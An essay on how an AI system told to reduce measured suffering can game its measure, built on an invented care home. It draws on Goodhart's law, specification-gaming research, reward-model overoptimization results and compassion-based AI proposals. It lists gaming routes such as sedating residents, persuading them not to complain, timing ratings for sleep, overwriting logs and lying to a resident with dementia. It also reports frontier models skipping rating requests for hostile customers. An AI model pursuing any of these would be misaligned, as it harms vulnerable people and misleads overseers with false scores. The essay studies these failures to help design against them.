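# How an AI Told to Reduce Suffering Can Game the Measure

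## What it means for an AI to reduce measured suffering

An AI system told to reduce suffering cannot observe suffering directly. Instead, its developers give it a number to lower, based on outward signs such as facial expressions, pulse readings, complaints and ratings. The number usually falls when people feel better, but it also falls when people stop showing how they feel or when nobody records it. A system that aims only to lower the number has no reason to prefer making people feel better. AI safety researchers call the general problem specification gaming. It is particularly relevant to suffering because several groups now propose compassion as the purpose of an AI system.

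### A care home with 100 residents

Suppose the operator of a care home installs an AI assistant to look after the comfort of its 100 residents, most of whom have dementia. The assistant talks with residents through a bedside speaker, plans the carers' rounds, suggests medication changes to the visiting doctor and keeps the log. Several times a day a carer, helped by camera software, rates each resident's distress from 0 (none) to 10. The operator gives the assistant one objective, to lower the average rating.

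The home is invented, but its parts resemble tools already in use. Hospitals use a 0–10 observed scale called Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD). An observer gives up to two points each for breathing, negative vocalisation, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be consoled, and a total of 2 or more indicates pain (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025, *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*). The same study tested PainChek, a phone and tablet app that scans the face for three seconds, looking for nine features associated with pain. A carer then ticks off up to 33 others.

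Such tools are needed because pain that people cannot put into words can go undetected and untreated, as NHS England points out in its account of the app. England's care regulator, the CQC, describes a provider that extended PainChek to all 23 of its homes and saw more pain relief and a 10% fall in antipsychotic use. A case study of one provider cannot separate the app's effect from that of other changes in the homes, but nothing in it suggests that scoring distress is a mistake. Carers in those homes responded to a high score by looking for the cause, whereas the invented assistant's only job is to lower the score.

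### From cause to score

A resident with an abscess under a molar feels pain that no one else can feel. *This is not the end* (Andersen, 2021) gives the definition of pain that the International Association for the Study of Pain adopted in 2020, which is "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. The association's notes, reproduced in *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?*, say that a person who cannot communicate may still be in pain.

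She has to express the pain for anyone else to learn of it. *Increased Pain Intensity Is Associated with Greater Verbal Communication Difficulty*, a study of how people talk and gesture about pain, describes this as a three-stage process: the sufferer has an experience, she encodes it in a message, and the recipient draws inferences from the message. Here the abscess comes before those stages, the carer records the inference as a rating in the log, and the home's average comes last, which makes a chain of five stages with four links.

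| Link | What ordinarily happens | How the assistant could lower the score there |
|---|---|---|
| Cause to felt experience | The abscess hurts | Send for a dentist, or get her an effective painkiller |
| Experience to expression and self-report | She grimaces, moans, and says that it hurts when somebody asks | Recommend a drug that slackens her face, or persuade her that complaining upsets the staff |
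| Expression to record | A carer or the camera software logs a 7 | Schedule the rating for an hour when she is asleep |
| Record to score | Software averages the day's ratings | Discard her rating as a sensor fault, or overwrite it |

The operator had in mind the dentist or the painkiller, which both act at the first link. The actions in the lower rows of the table also lower the average, but they act at the second, third or fourth link and leave the abscess hurting.

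An AI can interfere with the second link in more than one way because people express pain in more than one way. *A child in pain*, a psychologist's review, separates largely automatic reactions, such as grimaces and some cries, from purposeful ones, such as describing the pain or refusing to take part in an activity. It also notes that people often conceal pain to keep control of themselves and behave as others expect. A drug can suppress a grimace, while conversation can change what the person in pain tells the carer, which is easier if that person already tends to conceal pain.

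Care homes had trouble with this link before any AI system arrived. OODA Loop's *AI is changing how we quantify pain* recounts how staff at Orchard Care Homes, the provider in the regulator's case study, used to fill in a paper pain scale as a formality. They assumed agitated residents had behavioural problems, and those residents often received psychotropic sedatives. The staff weren't trying to game the scale, but sedation makes a resident less agitated even if her tooth still hurts. An optimizer scored on agitation could therefore improve its score by sedating residents without relieving their pain.

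Even when nobody interferes, the signs of pain match the experience only loosely. Sampson and colleagues compared two pain scales, PainChek and PAINAD, in 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals. The scores correlated at 0.53 when patients were resting and at 0.79 just after they had moved, which means the scales shared about 28% of their variation at rest and 62% after movement. At the standard cut-offs, PAINAD put 40% of the resting patients in pain, whereas only 14% of the PainChek ratings at rest showed even mild pain. Sampson and colleagues judge PainChek valid and reliable, which is fair by the usual standards for such instruments, but they compared it only with other observational scales. Self-report, which they call the gold standard, is hard for many people with dementia to give. An assistant free to choose the instrument could cut the recorded share of patients in pain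 by more than half without treating anyone.

### Goodhart's law

A distress rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen to a proxy once somebody aims at it. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). He was writing about money, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recalls that monetary measures had broken down after central banks adopted them as targets. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appeared two decades later in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), where the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern was writing about the auditing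 of British universities.

Goodhart's version is more useful in the care home because it is about a relationship in the data. Grimacing and pain stay correlated as long as carers respond to a grimace by looking for what hurts. If a system is rewarded for fewer grimaces, whether or not pain falls, the correlation can disappear without anyone changing the scale.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms that go by the name of Goodhart's law, and two of them closely fit the later links between suffering and its measure. In an "intermediary intervention", somebody fixes a variable on the causal path between the goal and the metric, which makes the two statistically independent. For example, if a drug has slackened a woman's face, a pain rating based on her face gives no information about her tooth. In "metric manipulation", somebody sets the metric directly, as when a teacher alters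 grades or the assistant overwrites a pain rating of 7.

Another of their mechanisms involves no gaming. If the metric is the goal plus random error, M = G + ε, then selecting the best values of M also selects favourable errors. If the assistant tries twenty care plans and keeps the one with the lowest suffering ratings, part of that plan's lead is luck, and the residents will be somewhat worse off than the ratings suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism "regressional" and hold that no inexact metric can avoid it. A gap between measured and actual suffering therefore doesn't prove that a system gamed the measure.

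They also describe an "extremal" form, in which heavy selection pushes a system into conditions where nobody has checked the proxy. Researchers test pain scales on wards where people wake, move about and complain. A home where every resident scores 0 for pain at every hour is unlike those wards. Deep sedation could produce those scores, because a deeply sedated person hardly cries out, frowns or needs consoling.

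How much harm follows depends on how the proxy errs. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which pushing further damages it. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. Long tails favour the strong form. A rating of 0 for a resident in severe pain is a very large error, and an assistant that searches for low ratings will tend to find ways to produce such errors if they exist.

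### Specification gaming and wireheading

Unlike Goodhart's law, which concerns the measure, specification gaming concerns the behaviour of a system that pursues it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, designers wanted a simulated robot to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down. In a grasping task, another system learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, so that the person judging the video thought it had grasped the object. The camera's role here corresponds to the carer's in the third link of the care-home chain.

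Language models do similar things with ratings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's eight settings, a model plays a customer service agent instructed to end each conversation by sending a link where the customer can rate it. Some of the simulated customers are friendly and some are belligerent. The measure of gaming is how much more often the model leaves out the link for the belligerent ones. Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Those models date largely from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The same problem would arise in the care home if an assistant asked contented residents for ratings but not miserable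 ones, because its ratings would then make the residents seem happier than they are.

The term wireheading has two senses. Wireheading a person means driving her pleasure signal directly, with an electrode or a drug, which changes what she feels whatever else is happening to her. Wireheading an AI means that the system drives its own reward signal. Krakovna and colleagues do not use the word, but they imagine a very advanced system doing this by hijacking the computer it runs on and setting its reward to a high value. They classify it as reward tampering, a broader term for an AI system changing the sensor, record or code that produces its score. An assistant in the care home that wireheaded itself would change its own score but not what any resident feels.

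### Measure failure and target failure

A measure failure occurs when the score falls but the suffering does not. Examples are the overwritten 7 and the resident whom the assistant has talked out of complaining. A better measure would help in both cases. If the operator had a perfect gauge of felt suffering, it would still show the toothache, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding it.

In a target failure, suffering really does fall, but the outcome is still bad because people lose something else they value. For example, the assistant might arrange for the woman to spend her remaining years in a dreamless sleep, free of pain, though a dentist could have treated the tooth in half an hour. The perfect gauge would correctly read 0, but she would have lost her waking life and any say in the matter. A more accurate gauge would only lead the assistant to this result more reliably, so the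 remedy has to be a different objective or a limit on what the assistant may do to pursue it.

A useful test of whether an AI has reduced suffering, and not just the measurement, is to ask what a perfect gauge of suffering would show. In practice the answer is often uncertain. Sedation is the hard case because one drug at one dose may leave a patient suffering without showing it, while another may end the suffering along with all other experience. An observer at the bedside can't tell which has happened.

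Target failure is formally Goodhart's law one level up, with suffering as a proxy for a good life. Distinguishing it from measure failure still matters in practice, because someone who mistakes a target failure for a measure failure will spend money on better sensors and make matters worse. The distinction also rests on a value judgement. Most people, and presumably the operator, would regard the dreamless sleep as a failure, but someone who holds that only reducing suffering matters would not, provided it causes no suffering elsewhere.

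### Compassion as an aim

Proposals to give AI systems compassion as their aim draw largely on Buddhist thought, and three of its terms recur in them. One is dukkha, which translators usually render as "suffering". It covers plain pain, the loss of pleasant things, and a general unsatisfactoriness present even in comfortable lives. A distress scale measures only the pain at best, so a resident who scores 0 all day may still have much of the other two.

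Karuna is compassion, the wish that beings be free of suffering. Buddhist texts pair it with metta, or loving-kindness, the wish that beings be happy. Both wishes are about how beings fare, not how they appear to an observer.

In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva is someone who vows to reach awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. Mahayana writers describe the vow as a commitment over many lifetimes.

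In a 2022 paper combining biology and Buddhist philosophy, Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and colleagues proposed the bodhisattva's vow as a design principle for AI. They interpret dukkha as "stress" in a technical sense, meaning the gap between an agent's current state and the state it seeks. In 2025, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues included "boundless care" among four contemplative principles they proposed building into advanced AI systems. In online discussions of AI safety, some people make the less technical argument that "alignment" leaves open whose goals a system should serve, whereas compassion at least gives an answer. Even in those discussions, some admit that a plain-language definition of compassion is too imprecise to train a system on without running into Goodhart's law.

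Does compassion, as the aim of an AI system, resist gaming any better than other aims do? A system that cared whether the woman's tooth hurt would have no reason to make her face go slack or edit the log. But its developers would still have to train and judge it by things they can observe, and a wish that beings be free of suffering does not by itself rule out the dreamless sleep.

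## Writing a compassion objective in a form a machine can pursue

To train a system on the wish that beings be free of suffering, developers first have to turn the wish into something a computer can calculate. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) interprets dukkha as stress, the gap between current and desired state. It then defines care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief.

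### Sensors turned outward

The definitions come from biology, where organisms stay alive by running homeostatic loops. An organism senses something, such as its body temperature, compares the reading with a set point, and acts to reduce the difference. Such a loop normally serves only the organism that runs it. Doctor and colleagues argue that it can be extended to others just by having its inward-facing sensors also take in information about other beings' states. The agent then treats another being's stress as an error in its own loop and works to reduce it.

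They illustrate this with cells joined by gap junctions, channels through which molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. The calcium that an injury releases doesn't indicate which cell was hurt, so a neighbouring cell responds as if it had been injured itself. Joined cells can't block information from passing between them, and harm to one reaches the next within seconds. An AI system in a care home has no such channel to the woman with the abscess, so its coupling to her is much weaker than the biological coupling that inspired it. It receives a camera image and a rating, and both can change while her tooth still hurts.

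An agent that monitors other beings isn't necessarily benevolent. Doctor and colleagues compare the bodhisattva with Māra, the tempter of Buddhist scripture, who attends to all beings in order to keep them from awakening. They argue that Māra's project is smaller, since keeping beings as they are takes less measuring and changing than helping them. But both monitor all beings, so developers have to specify that other beings' stress is something to reduce.

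That part is easy in software. Doctor and colleagues liken stress to a loss function, which measures how far a learning system's output is from the expected one. They also liken it to negative reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

### A simulation with two agents

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built a small working version. One simulated agent, the Possessor, can either eat food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is High or Low. High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1 at each step, and only food restores it. An agent's drive, which stands in for stress, is −ln P*, where the experimenters set the desirability P* at 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. The drive is therefore about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low.

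A Possessor that minimized only its own drive rarely passed food, and letting it observe the Partner's energy made little difference. It learned to share when the experimenters added half of the Partner's drive to its own:

D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner

With both the coupling and the observation, the agent learned to pass food mainly when the Partner was hungry. In this setting, knowing about the Partner's distress did not lead the agent to help unless that distress was also part of its objective.

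Sharing also emerged in a further experiment, where the Possessor could no longer read the Partner's energy directly. Instead it saw an "emotional expression", five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from the Partner's energy state. Both agents had the same network, so the Possessor could learn from its own states which expression went with which energy level, and then use this to infer the Partner's energy.

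This success depends on conditions that a care home lacks. The Partner cannot conceal its expression, but people often conceal pain. The Possessor calibrates on its own expressions. An AI assistant has no toothache or facial expression to calibrate on, so it would have to learn from labels that people supply. Passing food is also the only thing the Possessor can do to the Partner. If the designers added a third action that made a hungry Partner look fed, the estimated drive would fall just as it does after a meal, and D would not favour the meal.

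The design does prevent one form of gaming. Yoshida and Man reward the agent in proportion to the change in drive from one step to the next, so a rise in drive subtracts as much reward as an equal fall adds. An agent that starved its partner in order to feed it would lose slightly overall, because the penalty would come first and later rewards count for less. If a developer rewarded an assistant for every instance of relief without penalizing it for new distress, the assistant would have a reason to cause some.

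Drives are never negative, so adding a person to a sum like D can never lower the total. A system that minimized this sum and could choose its own sensors would get the lowest total by monitoring nobody. Doctor and colleagues accept that caring about more beings brings more problems to solve, and they present the bodhisattva's vow as a glad acceptance of endless work. But stress reduction alone gives an agent no reason to take such a vow. Developers would have to set the list of people and the weight on each, and prevent the system from changing either.

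### The boundless-care expression

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, work within active inference, a framework from neuroscience. An active inference agent keeps a statistical model of the world and tries to keep its observations close to what the model predicts. The quantity it minimizes is called free energy, a computable upper limit on how surprising its observations are. To represent boundless care, Laukkonen and colleagues propose that an AI model other agents and give high precision to their distress signals, which means treating those signals as reliable. They illustrate the idea with an expression which, once its integral is written as an average, reads:

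$$F_{\text{care}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln q(s,w,u) - \ln p(o\mid s,w,\gamma_w) - \ln p(s,w\mid u) - \ln p(u)\big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| o | Observations | Camera readings, words, ratings |
| s | The AI's own states | What the assistant is doing and has done |
| w | Others' well-being | Whether the woman's tooth hurts |
| u | Policies, or courses of action | Send for a dentist; recommend a drug |
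| q(s, w, u) | The AI's current estimate of s, w and u, as probabilities | "Probably in pain" |
| p(o \| s, w, γ_w) | How probable the observations are, given s and w | How often a person in pain grimaces |
| γ_w | Precision | How much weight signals about well-being receive |
| p(s, w \| u) | What the AI expects of itself and others under a policy | How she will fare if the dentist comes |
| p(u) | How probable each policy is before any evidence | A habit of calling the dentist early |

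The sign E with the subscript q stands for an average over everything the AI considers possible, weighted by its estimate q.

*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* sets out the standard decomposition of free energy into the error in the agent's estimate plus the surprise of its observations, −ln p(o). The AI can therefore lower F_care by improving its estimate of how people are doing, or by acting so that it observes what it expects. Actual suffering appears nowhere in the expression, since w is a variable inside the AI's model.

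The expression, as it stands, also does not favour high well-being over low. Suppose the assistant has learned that the woman moans on nine afternoons out of ten. A moan then has a surprise of −ln 0.9, about 0.1, and a quiet afternoon has a surprise of −ln 0.1, about 2.3. If the dentist cured her, the surprise would go up until the assistant learned to expect quiet afternoons. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the general point that, without preferences, the minimum of free energy is an accurate picture of the world, and that it also involves a state the agent favours only when preferences are included.

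A signal's precision determines how far it moves the estimate, but even high precision doesn't supply the missing preference. Suppose the prior estimate of her distress is 2 out of 10, with a precision of 1, and a camera reads 7. If both have bell-curve errors, the new estimate is their average, weighted by precision, which is 4.5 if the reading has precision 1 and 6.5 if it has precision 9. The higher precision is useful because it prevents the assistant from explaining away her moans. But if a drug slackens her face and the camera reads 0, the estimate falls to 1.0 at the lower precision and 0.2 at the higher, so an assistant that gives her face more weight is also more easily misled by it. A developer could give distress readings more weight than calm ones, though γ_w would then have to depend on the reading.

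Active inference represents a preference as an expectation, much as Yoshida and Man gave High energy a desirability of 0.95. A developer could write that expectation over observations, so that the assistant expects low camera readings and acts to get them, but then low readings alone would satisfy it completely. It is better to write the expectation into p(s, w | u), where the developer can make the assistant expect people to be well.

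For this to work, the model also has to represent that the drug flattens faces, or the assistant will mistake a slack face for a sign of comfort. In F_care a policy affects observations only through s and w, so s would have to include the fact that she has had the drug. The developer also has to keep the assistant's preference separate from its forecast. If one distribution represents both, then whenever the signals become uninformative, the estimate falls back on the expectation that she is well, and the assistant counts missing evidence as success.

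Laukkonen and colleagues present the expression as an illustration and don't claim that a contemplative AI must use active inference. Researchers are still testing agents of this kind in simulation. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), for instance, involved no human participants.

### Both sides of the gap

Even a system with perfect knowledge of a person's stress could reduce it without improving her situation. In *Engineering Compassion*, the systems designer Ty Sullberg notes that an active inference agent can close a gap between its model and the world "from either side", by updating the model or by acting on the world. An assistant can close another person's gap in the same two ways. Suppose a resident wants her daughter to visit four times a month, but the daughter comes once. The assistant can close the gap by arranging three more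 visits or by persuading the resident to be content with one. A formula that measures only the size of the gap scores both results the same.

Doctor and colleagues describe the target as "contextual and non-stationary", which is realistic because people change what they want. Such a change is not always the result of cheating. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend holding goals lightly, and a resident might decide for herself that one good visit is enough. But the assistant is cheating if it tries to change her wishes because that is easier than reaching the daughter. Philosophers call wishes that have shrunk to fit poor circumstances "adaptive preferences".

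A later definition of stress can be gamed in another way. *Building Bodhisattvas*, a 2024 Buddhistdoor article by Doctor, defines stress as "the perception of a mismatch between apparent reality and ideals". If an assistant is judged only on that perception, it could reduce the stress of a resident with dementia by falsely telling her that her daughter came yesterday. The article predicts that a system which avoids stress will become less intelligent, but this prediction is about the system's development and adds no penalty for deceiving the resident.

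The vow is harder to game than the formula. Doctor and colleagues express its attitude as "Whatever may make them flourish, let them have it!", which takes the beings' needs as the starting point. To build this into an objective, a developer would have to measure the gap against wishes the system had not helped to change, and would need a way to identify them.

### The dark room

Critics of the free-energy framework have raised a related objection, that an agent whose only goal was to minimize its own surprise would do best to stay in a dark room forever. The review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have purposes beyond reducing surprise.

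Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise is always relative to an agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* restates this in symbols. The agent minimizes H[S|m], the average surprise of its states given its model m, rather than H[S], the average surprise of those states taken by themselves. Natural selection and experience have given animals models in which they are fed and watered, so most would find life in a dark room highly surprising and would try to leave.

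This works as a defence of the framework, although it moves much of the explanation into the model. It depends on the agent in the room also being the agent whose surprise counts, which is not the case when an AI system looks after somebody else.

If the system minimizes its own surprise, as in F_care, the resident's aversion to the dark has no direct effect on the total. Natural selection gave the system no expectation that she will eat, talk and go outdoors, and a person alone in a dark room does little that is hard to predict. Minimizing surprise therefore favors the dark room again, this time with the resident in it. A developer can prevent this by writing in an expectation that residents lead active lives. The reply identifies where the developer has to solve the problem, but it does not provide the solution.

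If the system minimizes her surprise instead, the reply holds as long as her model stays the same, but experience shapes that model. After a year in a dim, silent room, she may have come to expect it, and H[S|m] will have fallen because m has changed. Her expectations protect her only if the system cannot reshape them, or if the objective scores her life against the expectations she had before.

### If compassion is not a quantity

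These formulas leave much out, which fits Sullberg's view that karuna "probably can't be fully specified" and is "not a good to optimize toward". In his account, Buddhist tradition points at compassion without defining it. *Lessons from Buddhist ethics for AI* (2026), by the Tibetan monk Geshe Lodoe Sangpo and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, takes up a similar theme. The summary in Civic AI Network's *compassion and ai* describes compassion as a way of being, not a skill that developers can train into a system.

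Sullberg still thinks engineers can do something, because compassion shows in goals and actions they can describe, and they can distinguish it from similar states such as pity or flattery. He lists three things a system would need. Recognition means reading what beings actually need. Non-exclusion means ruling out no class of beings in advance. Equanimity means being able to model another's stress and act on it "without being coupled to it".

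Equanimity conflicts with Yoshida and Man's finding that their agents helped only when the experimenters coupled the drives. Coupling gives an agent a reason to relieve distress, but also a reason to make distress appear to fall, and removing it removes both reasons. Sullberg doesn't propose a mechanism that would move a decoupled system to act. A developer could train the system to behave as a compassionate carer would, with no distress score in its objective. Training would then need some other measure of how well the system is doing because, as Doctor and colleagues observe, every machine-learning method needs a mathematically well-defined goal.

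### What the developer still has to supply

Laukkonen and colleagues describe three ways to put their principles into an AI system. The most ambitious is a contemplative architecture, in which care is part of how the system models the world, as in F_care. They concede that it depends on further progress in active inference, and that a system could have such features without understanding them. The architecture would still need data that link observations to well-being. In the care home, those data would be ratings, which contain errors.

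The second way is a written charter. It adapts Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers against a list of principles and then trains on the revisions. A separate classifier checks each output and blocks or revises violations. One sample clause reads, "Regard every being's suffering as your own signal of misalignment". Another requires the rest of the charter to be interpreted in terms of relieving suffering, so a model could conclude that a clause about consent doesn't apply whenever sedation would relieve more suffering. The training signal is a judgement about whether a text complies, and Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that a system might satisfy the wording while bypassing the intent.

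The third way is reinforcement learning on the model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers could reward steps that show care, such as those that equate helping others with helping oneself. Laukkonen and colleagues call designing an authentic reward a key challenge. A model rewarded for compassionate reasoning may learn to write it even if its actions are not compassionate.

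Someone or something has to grade that reasoning. Laukkonen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the grader in a pilot experiment that prompted a model without training it. GPT-4o scored each answer on seven criteria, including harmfulness (20% of the weight), empathetic tone (15%) and constructive guidance (10%). It was given the request and the answer, but not what happened to anyone afterwards. That is reasonable for a first test of written answers, but using the same scores to reward an assistant that acts in the world would leave out the effects of its actions.

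For the near term, Sullberg suggests fine-tuning, evaluations and prompts that steer a model towards compassion. Fine-tuning is further training on examples that somebody has to choose. Suppose an annotator compares two transcripts from the care home. In one, the assistant tenderly comforts the woman for ten minutes. In the other, it says that it is calling the dentist and ends the conversation. If the annotator prefers the warmer transcript, the assistant learns to offer comfort instead of calling the dentist.

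## Working out when gaming beats real relief

An assistant scored on distress ratings won't always game them, because real relief, such as treating an abscess, lowers the ratings too. If treatment were always the best way to lower them, the operator wouldn't need to change the objective. Whether gaming works better than treatment depends on the resources each action uses, how far it lowers the ratings, and which resource the assistant runs out of first.

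### The care-home calculation

The numbers here are invented. Suppose all 100 residents are in pain, each with a distress rating of 7, and the assistant has a budget of 100 units of money and staff time. It can take at most one action per resident.

| Action | Cost | Fall in score | Fall in suffering | Other loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the cause | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Sedate | 1 | 5 | 5 | Waking life |
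| Silence | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | None counted |

Silencing covers anything that stops pain from showing, such as talking a resident out of complaining. The table assumes that sedation ends suffering, though a particular drug may not.

Silencing lowers the score by 6 points per unit spent, compared with 5 for sedation and 1 for treatment. But silencing all 100 residents costs only 50 units and lowers the total score by 300. Sedating them all uses the whole budget and lowers the total by 500, so an optimizer sedates everyone.

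Now suppose the operator bans sedation. Silencing all 100 residents still costs 50 units, which leaves 50. Treating a resident instead of silencing her costs 3.5 units more and lowers the score by one more point, so the assistant can afford 14 such changes. It therefore silences 86 residents and treats 14. The score falls by 314 points (86 × 3 + 14 × 4), but suffering falls by only 56. Spending the whole budget on treatment could have treated 25 residents and reduced suffering by 100.

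A perfect gauge of suffering would make silencing worthless but do nothing to discourage sedation.

| Measure | Sedation | What the optimizer does | Fall in score | Fall in suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress rating | Allowed | Sedates 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Distress rating | Banned | Silences 86, treats 14 | 314 | 56 |
| Perfect gauge | Banned | Treats 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect gauge | Allowed | Sedates 100 | 500 | 500 |

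Silencing is a failure of the measure and sedation is a failure of the target, so the operator gets 25 treated residents only by both fixing the measure and banning sedation. The ban also limits the fall in suffering to at most 100, compared with 500 without it.

Partial improvements can achieve little. Suppose sedation is still banned and a better scale detects most of the silencing, so that silencing lowers the score by 1 point instead of 3. The optimizer still silences 86 residents and treats 14. Raising the cost of silencing works only once that cost passes 3 units, six times the original figure. A smaller budget makes things worse. With 50 units and the original scale, the optimizer silences everyone and treats nobody, although 50 units would pay for 12 treatments.

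### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The calculation assumes that an action can change the score and suffering by different amounts. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways this can happen into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional variant, the option that scores best on a noisy measure, such as the best-rated of twenty care plans, tends to owe part of its score to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It says this variant seems the easiest to beat, because a statistician can allow for the noise in advance.

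In the extremal variant, selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. One cause is an overly simple model. A developer might assume that pain rises steadily with moaning, which could be accurate enough on an ordinary ward but badly wrong for a resident too exhausted to moan. Another cause is a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A facial pain scale can likewise read too low when a patient is deeply sedated.

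In the causal variant, the operator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the suffering it tracks, even if the operator fully understands that link. The drug that slackens a face and the overwritten rating are both examples. Acting on a shared cause can also break the link, though it can do real good. Suppose bad nights make residents both sore and irritable, and the home tracks irritability to gauge soreness. If the assistant fixes everyone's sleep, both fall. The remaining irritability has other causes, such as boredom, so it is a poor guide to soreness, and reducing it further may relieve nobody's pain.

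The adversarial variant involves a second agent with its own goals. That agent may act first, knowing which metric the operator uses. For example, a supplier who knows that the home buys whichever drug lowers facial pain scores can test many compounds and offer the ones that relax faces. Or the operator may create the problem by giving the agent an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. The assistant that silences 86 residents is an example, because the operator made the score its goal and it found a way to improve the score that he hadn't considered.

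The categories overlap. Silencing, for example, is adversarial because of who does it and causal because of how it works. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that "regressional" doesn't describe what Goodhart's original law was about. Both objections are reasonable, but the regressional category is worth keeping separate because it is the only one whose size a designer can calculate with a formula.

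### How much of a selected gain is real

Suppose the assistant can choose among many care plans. Each plan gives some real relief G, and the ratings show M = G + Z, where Z is noise. If G and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the real relief to expect from a plan that measures m is

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\mathbb{E}[G]+(m-\mathbb{E}[M])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

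This formula comes, in different notation, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). If the noise and the relief have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a plan that measures 3 points better than average is really 1.5 points better, on average. If the noise has three times the variance of the relief, only a quarter of the gain is real. Harder selection still produces more relief in both cases, because the real gain is a fixed fraction of the measured gain.

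Rare, very large errors change this. In another invented example, the real relief from different plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The ratings are exact for 999 plans in 1,000, but the other plan happens to block the camera, so the software logs zero distress whatever the residents feel. The assistant tries n plans and keeps the one with the lowest distress ratings.

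| Plans tried | Chance that the chosen plan blocks the camera | Average real relief, compared with a random plan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0 |

Searching through more plans helps residents up to a point. After that, the search mostly finds plans that block the camera, which are no better for residents than plans picked at random.

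Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the real value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. They assume that V and X are independent, V has a finite average, and X has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than V's. As the minimum U for accepting an option rises, the average V of the accepted options returns to the average for all options, so none of the gain is real. If X instead has a sufficiently light tail and V has no upper limit, the average V of the accepted options grows without bound.

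In the strong form of Goodhart's law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. This happens if the discrepancies between the two follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. A plan with a good score is then a better choice than one with an extremely high score.

When developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), their standard precaution against such errors is a penalty for moving far from the original model. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well with the reward model. Developers usually measure the distance from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

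Kwa and colleagues show that this precaution can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, yet have no more real value than that model. Such a policy behaves like the original almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. If an error of size t occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/t, its contribution to the average reward stays constant as t grows, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. A care-home assistant with such a policy would behave like its predecessor on nearly every shift. The proof shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely produce a different kind of policy.

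They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, along with 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and used an optimizer to search for inputs with high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. A policy that used the best input they found 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.03 in reward, while greatly increasing its divergence.

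Light tails are reassuring only if errors are also independent of real value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. They give a counterexample in which the reward is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones. Although the noise is normally distributed with a mean of zero, the highest scores go to middling options with lucky errors, and selecting harder for high scores still picks those options. A distress scale could behave like this if carers agreed about residents who are obviously well or obviously in agony and guessed about everyone else.

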